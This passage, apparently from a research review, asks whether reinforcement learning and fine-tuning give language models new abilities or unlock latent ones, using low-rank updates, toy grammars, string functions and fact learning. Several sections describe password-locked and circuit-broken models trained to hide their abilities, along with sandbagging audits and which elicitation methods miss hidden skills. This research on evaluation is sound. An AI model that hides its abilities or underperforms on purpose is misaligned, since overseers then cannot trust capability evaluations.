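In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) build on earlier findings that the largest rank-one part of each update, scaled up to the size of the full update, produces nearly all the reasoning gain from RLVR. They trained models on Countdown and reduced the accumulated update to this part every ten steps. Test accuracy was only slightly lower than with ordinary training. They describe the rank-one part as a switch that activates reasoning.

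The rest of the update also mattered, since keeping only the rank-one part lowered the score of a 32-billion-weight model trained with DAPO from 53.4% to 46.7% on IFEval, the test of following precise instructions. A rank-one update also isn't especially small. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 large matrices in its layers, and a rank-one change to all of them takes about 2.5 million numbers in total, or about 5 megabytes at 16 bits per number.

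A low-rank change can also accompany a large gain on a task that the base model almost always fails. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a rank-two adapter with 0.11% as many weights as the model raised accuracy on the two-step arithmetic problems from 0.9% to 59.6%. The original model could already do some of the single steps, so the gain may come from recombining existing abilities, but we can't determine this from the adapter's rank.

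Even a rank-one change $uv^{\top}$ to a single matrix could create a connection that the base model lacks. If $v$ were the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found and $u$ a direction that makes the model reconsider, the network would start responding to a signal that previously had no such effect. An evaluator can test this by adding $u$ to the base model's activations. If adding a constant amount of $u$ produces the whole skill, the update probably activated an ability the base model already had. If adding $u$ helps only when its strength follows $v^{\top}x$ from token to token, where $x$ is the matrix's input, the new connection contributes to the skill.

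## Checking the tests on models whose history is known

Evaluators usually can't check whether these tests gave the right answer for an ordinary model, because pre-training uses so much text that nobody knows which skills it demonstrated or how often. To measure how often a test is wrong, researchers need models built so that the answer is known in advance.

Researchers have made models with known histories in two ways. Some teach a model an ability and then hide it, so any test that classifies the ability as new is wrong. Others leave an ability out of pre-training, so any test that classifies it as latent is wrong.

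### Hiding an ability behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. They made the programming version in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights on GPT-4's solutions, which made it a strong programmer.
2. They fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, to imitate the strong one, so that it would at least attempt the problems.
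3. They trained another copy of the DeepSeek model to give the strong model's answers when the prompt contained the password and the weak model's answers when it didn't.

Under these tests, a model has an ability if some prompt brings it out without supplying it. The password brings out the model's programming ability but contains no information about programming, so the ability must be in the weights.

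Without the password, the locked model programs about as badly as Pythia-1B, so anyone testing with an ordinary prompt would wrongly conclude that every successfully locked model lacks the ability. Repeated sampling can also fail. If the locked model imitated Pythia-1B perfectly, the two models would have the same pass@k score at every $k$, and no number of samples would reveal the hidden ability.

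Fine-tuning on correct examples worked much better. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example without the password often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples worked little better than 4. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, took a few hundred examples. The amounts of information may differ less than the numbers of examples do. A choice among four options carries about 2 bits if the model guesses evenly, so 300 answers carry about 600 bits. The 300-token solution in the earlier example carried 150 bits.

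Fine-tuning on examples from one part of a task usually restored performance on the other parts, sometimes even when each part had its own password. A model can't learn geometry from a few algebra solutions, so this is good evidence that the fine-tuning brought out an existing ability.

Training on poor examples could make part of the ability look missing. When the examples came from Llama-7B, which often got the problems wrong, the locked model became more accurate than Llama-7B but stayed below its score with the password, however many examples it was trained on. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, training on correct reference answers still left the model far below its password score, but training on the strong model's own answers eliminated the difference.

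Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities with rewards alone. In one method, the model answered 640 problems per round and then trained on the best 64 answers. After 50 rounds, this recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining mistakes. It worked less well on mathematics when the visible answers imitated Pythia-1B, because few of them were correct. Reinforcement learning can therefore fail to recover an ability that the model has.

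### Hiding an ability more thoroughly

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit-breaking to make the ability harder to recover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) explains that this method starts with a password-locked model and trains both its internal representations and its answers to differ when the password is absent.

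Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, steering and fine-tuning as ways to recover hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked for both the password-locked and the circuit-broken models, but steering failed. On programming problems, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. Combining methods tended to help.

These failures matter for interpreting the earlier experiments that tried to reproduce fine-tuned behaviour in a base model. An evaluator who used only prompts and steering on the circuit-broken model would have concluded that it couldn't program. If fine-tuning then made it a good programmer, the evaluator would have thought the ability was new.

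Tests of internal mechanisms can also look better than they are if researchers already know what to look for. The simplest way to find the components that hide an ability is to compare the model's activations with and without the password, but an evaluator who has the password doesn't need the test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* therefore replaces the password with the opening of an answer, which partly restores the ability, and compares the model's activations with and without that opening.

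*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind test in which a team had to identify models that performed below their real ability. Several internal methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the test, when they knew the answers. They warn that these results are weak evidence that the methods would have worked blind. The test also involved only ten models and one team. Even a team that judged all ten models correctly could have a true accuracy as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence.

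### Whether hidden abilities are too easy to find

Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why an ability that researchers have just hidden may be much easier to recover than one that pre-training left unused. A password lock can follow one simple rule, whereas an ordinary model's behaviour may depend on its context in complicated ways. The researchers also trained the locked models to be good at the task, so the hidden skill was probably more prominent than one picked up from scattered pre-training text.

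The locks were also fragile. Fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly improved accuracy on two of the four main tasks, even though these were the kind of poor answers the lock was meant to produce. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often leaves an old ability intact under a thin wrapper.

To check whether this fragility came from adding the lock late, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers with 18 million weights to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. Without the password, 16 of the 32 functions did nothing. Some models had this lock from the start of training, while others learned all the functions first and were locked later by fine-tuning. Models locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number.

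That makes the main results more credible, but it doesn't remove the objection. Even the models locked from the start had been trained to perform all 32 functions whenever the password was present, whereas a base model trained on a few hundred documents describing a method may never have had to use it.

### An ability that appears before prompts can reach it

The image generators trained by Park, Okawa and colleagues offer a more natural case, because nobody tried to hide anything. As described earlier, these models had to draw small blue circles, which were missing from their training pictures. The researchers tested saved copies of a model throughout training with three kinds of request:

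- An ordinary request used the same description format as in training.
- An activation intervention added or subtracted the directions that represented particular concepts, such as blue.
- An exaggerated request asked for a stronger colour than normal, for example by changing the red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

Both alternatives began to work at around 6,000 training steps in all five runs. The ordinary request began to work at around 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in the others. An evaluator who used only ordinary requests would have dated the ability at least 2,000 steps too late, or missed it.

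The same interventions failed on copies of the model saved before about 6,000 steps. If the interventions had supplied the ability themselves, they should have worked on those copies too. The researchers also took the part of the finished model that processes requests and put it into earlier copies. With this change, copies began to draw the right pictures from about 6,000 steps. Much of the later learning therefore seems to have connected the request to an ability the model already had.

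The result was similar with photographs of celebrities. Interventions could get the model to produce women wearing hats from around 500,000 training steps, but an ordinary request still couldn't after 2 million.

We can be less sure here than in the password case that the model had the ability, because the researchers infer this from the success of their own interventions. But quite different methods gave nearly the same date, which would be a strange coincidence if the model had acquired nothing at that point.

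### Teaching a model to combine functions

To test for new abilities, researchers need something the model hasn't learned. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses invented functions that transform strings of letters. Suppose $f$ reverses a string and $g$ writes it twice. Applying $f$ and then $g$ to "ab" gives "baba". A model might know each function but be unable to apply one to the result of the other.

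The model first learned the individual functions through next-token training. After reinforcement learning on combinations of functions, it could solve combinations it hadn't seen, including ones with more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

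The training problems mattered as well as the training method. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. They also argue that the usual pass@k result, in which the base model catches up when given more samples, holds only for tasks the base model can already solve fairly often. On harder combinations, more samples didn't close the gap in the same way.

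On the earlier ladder of claims, this is recombination. It is hard to claim more, because the model had already learned every component. Even recombination may be too strong a claim, since Yuan and colleagues started with a large model whose pre-training included many nested formulas and computer programs. The model may therefore have been able to combine functions before it learned these particular ones.

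Other experiments give reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained models on chains of their arithmetic problems, where each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if earlier supervised training had included two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the separate parts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

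The difficulty of the first training problems may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next in 5% of attempts. It would solve a two-part chain once in 20 attempts, a three-part chain once in 400 and a five-part chain once in 160,000. Reinforcement learning could reinforce the correct solutions to two-part chains, but training on five-part chains would produce almost no correct solutions to reinforce.

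### How much earlier practice reinforcement learning needs

Training the base model from scratch removes most of the doubt about what was in its training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, did this with models of 100 million weights. They generated word problems from diagrams showing which quantities depend on which, then wrote them as stories about zoos or schools. They trained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, and counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

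The researchers then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty. The result depended on how far the test problems lay beyond pre-training:

| Operations in test problem | Base model's pass@128 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Close to its maximum | Pass@1 rose, but pass@128 didn't |
| 11–14 | Above zero | Pass@128 rose if training used problems of this difficulty |
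| 15–20 | Close to zero | Pass@128 rose if training used problems with 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. The first row resembles what Yue and colleagues found on standard maths tests, and the other two rows resemble Yuan and colleagues' results. The two groups may therefore disagree partly because their test problems differed in how similar they were to what their base models had practised.

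The rises in pass@128 that Zhang and colleagues call true capability gains don't by themselves show a new ability. Reweighting could easily raise the success rate per attempt on a problem from 0.1% to 0.6%, and that would raise its pass@128 from 12% to 54%. The training history is better evidence. No pre-training problem had more than 10 operations, so a model that solves one with 20 must be extending what it practised, although each operation is familiar.

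A second experiment varied how often one story setting appeared in pre-training. The models saw problems of every length in a familiar setting, but only two-operation problems in the rarer one. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, on problems with up to 20 operations. When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training, the models failed to transfer their skill to it. When it made up 1%, they succeeded even on the longest problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

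Some of these solutions, particularly the shorter ones, copied the structure of problems from the familiar setting. Longer solutions more often had structures unlike those in that setting, which suggests that the models were doing more than replacing one set of words with another.

Zhang and colleagues also provide evidence that supervised training can extend a skill. They continued next-token training on problems with 11–14 operations, using about as much computation as for reinforcement learning. On new problems of that length, this worked better than reinforcement learning alone. On problems with 15–20 operations, a small amount of supervised training followed by a lot of reinforcement learning worked best. Yuan and colleagues' failure with next-token training may therefore depend on the task and the examples.

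### Checking every step of a solution

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) went further by making every step of a model's work checkable. They invented a grammar of 20 symbols, each of which can expand into certain short strings. For example, if a rule lets *b* expand into *dff*, a model can also contract *dff* back to *b*. They trained a small transformer on long chains of these steps.

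The model then had to reduce a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time was too long to fit, so the model had to combine several steps into one. For example, with the rules *ae* → *c* and *bc* → *a*, it could contract *bae* directly to *a*. The pre-training examples contained no combined steps.

The base model made 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems. It solved 62.5% of the easiest group and none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. It failed almost 33,000 attempts at those 32 problems, so its average success rate on them was probably below one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems from these groups within 16 attempts, although its training hadn't included problems that hard.

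As the earlier calculations showed, reweighting can make a one-in-10,000 solution common, so these counts alone don't establish how the model improved. The record of its steps is more informative. Training first made the model better at single steps. Valid combined steps began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by about iteration 12,500. By the end, the model had built up a stock of shortcuts that it reused, and most of its combined steps were ones it had also used earlier in training.

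A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on its own successful solutions. Scores rose faster at first but then levelled off, and many of the resulting shortcuts broke the rules of the grammar. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so a solution could count as successful even if it contained an invalid step.

GRPO can discourage such steps because it also learns from failures. Suppose $n$ of $G$ attempts succeed, and a certain step appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. Leaving out details such as the KL penalty, the pressure to use the step more often is proportional to

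$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The step's rate in successes minus its rate in failures is $0.5-0.75=-0.25$, so GRPO makes the step less common. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy only the four successes, two of which contain the step.

How contractions were arranged in the pre-training data also mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared base models trained on contractions equally often, some mostly in isolation and others more often in a row. Reinforcement learning produced far more shortcuts in the models that had more often been trained on contractions in a row. The model needed practice in using the rules one after another, as well as learning each rule.

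This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the model's earlier training didn't contain. But the token limit made the problems hard. Given 1,000 tokens, the base model might have solved many of them one step at a time. Training certainly gave the model a shorter method, but showing that the trained model can solve problems the base model can't would require a test with a higher limit.

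### Learning new facts

Facts are easier to classify than skills, because a model is unlikely to work out an obscure date or birthplace from other knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, already knew the answers. They asked each question with ten different prompts, and for each prompt they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 16 more. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown.

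This sampling test worked well. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on other facts, it correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions, but over 95% of the best-known ones if training stopped at the right time.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training examples were unknown, its accuracy on separate questions peaked after it had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the unknown ones. This fits the idea that teaching a model something new takes more information than bringing out what it already has, which Donoway and colleagues also found for skills. Learning speed was therefore a useful sign of whether the model already had the information.

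Once the model had learned the unknown facts, it became worse at recalling others. The table compares training that stopped at the best point with training that continued until the model had learned every example:

| Facts used in fine-tuning | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, fully trained | Best-known facts, stopped early | Best-known facts, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
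| Facts that the model often but not always got right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model learned, by about 0.8 points for each additional tenth of the training set that those facts made up. It fell less on questions about kinds of relation that were absent from the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think the model was learning to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support, which would make it more likely to hallucinate (state false things as fact).

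Replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know" avoided this decline. The model then answered only 56–59% of test questions but got 61.8% of those right, even after full training. All these results come from one model and short factual questions.

A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), suggests a mechanism. After a model learns new facts, the names in the answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned an obscure founder's name might therefore give that name when asked about someone else.

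### Which tests gave the right verdict

The results for hidden abilities show which methods found them and which missed them:

| Test | Found the ability | Missed the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | — | Locked language models, and image models for at least 2,000 steps |
| Better prompts | Locked and circuit-broken models on multiple-choice questions, and image models | Circuit-broken model on programming |
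| Steering or activation interventions | Image models | Locked and circuit-broken models on multiple-choice questions |
| A few correct examples | Password-locked models on programming and mathematics | Part of the ability to explain mistakes in code |
| Reinforcement learning | Password-locked models on programming | Much of the mathematics when visible answers were very poor |

In these experiments, success in bringing out an ability was a much more reliable sign than failure. But the experiments with locked models can't show how often a test would find an ability in a model that lacked it. To measure that, an evaluator would have to give the same few examples to a similar model that had never learned to program. There are partial controls of this kind. The interventions failed on the youngest image models, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues' methods got almost nothing out of untrained networks.

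Repeated sampling correctly identified abilities missing from pre-training on the hardest grammar problems, within the number of samples allowed, and on most unknown facts. It couldn't show that the grammar model had the parts of a solution. Researchers could tell recombining those parts from learning wholly new information only because they knew the rules and could inspect each step.

The tests that compare internal mechanisms or measure information have been checked less often on models with a known history. Jain and colleagues used models with a known counting algorithm, while Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill before measuring how much information the models needed. No experiment covered here applied every test to the same models, so nobody can yet rank the tests by error rate.

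### From small models to large ones

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained model about 100 times as large as their first. The model had to simplify logical circuits written in unfamiliar symbols. Supervised training taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time, and reinforcement learning then used problems too long to solve this way.

Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved the long problems in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts at each problem, it solved 27 of 40 in the easiest group, and 20, 6 and 4 of 40 in three increasingly difficult groups. Every success used a valid combined step. The researchers also tested a shortcut that training had never required, and the model used it correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.

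This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't limited to tiny models. The model's history is less certain here, though, because the rules of logic may have appeared many times in Qwen3-4B's pre-training data. New symbols prevent it from repeating a memorised formula, but it could still recognise a familiar formula once it has learned what the symbols mean.

The gain from training on joined problems in *Composition-RL*, described earlier for a model with 4 billion weights, also appeared in larger models. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this training raised average accuracy on three-level problems from 46.4% to 73.7% for a model with 8 billion weights, from 70.1% to 80.4% for one with 14 billion, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for one with 30 billion. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the original models could have solved the same problems with more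 attempts.

Results also depend on how the skills are combined. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on them above 69%, but that models usually still failed problems that required combining two skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, they passed 60–70% of tests that combined features in new ways, such as a box that moved and rotated, up from almost none. They still failed almost every test that required a new kind of solution.

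*RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that programs are easier to combine because a model can join separate pieces of code, whereas a maths problem may require a new idea to connect two methods. A result from string functions or a toy grammar is therefore more likely to hold for tasks where one step's output feeds directly into the next. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills helps less with combinations.

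The exact thresholds from small models probably won't carry over to large ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 1% of pre-training was about 100 million tokens of practice with one kind of story, and 0.1%, which wasn't enough, was about 10 million. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 1% would be 100 billion, far more than most skills could receive. A large model may need a much smaller share because it can learn from related material, but we can't tell from these experiments how small.
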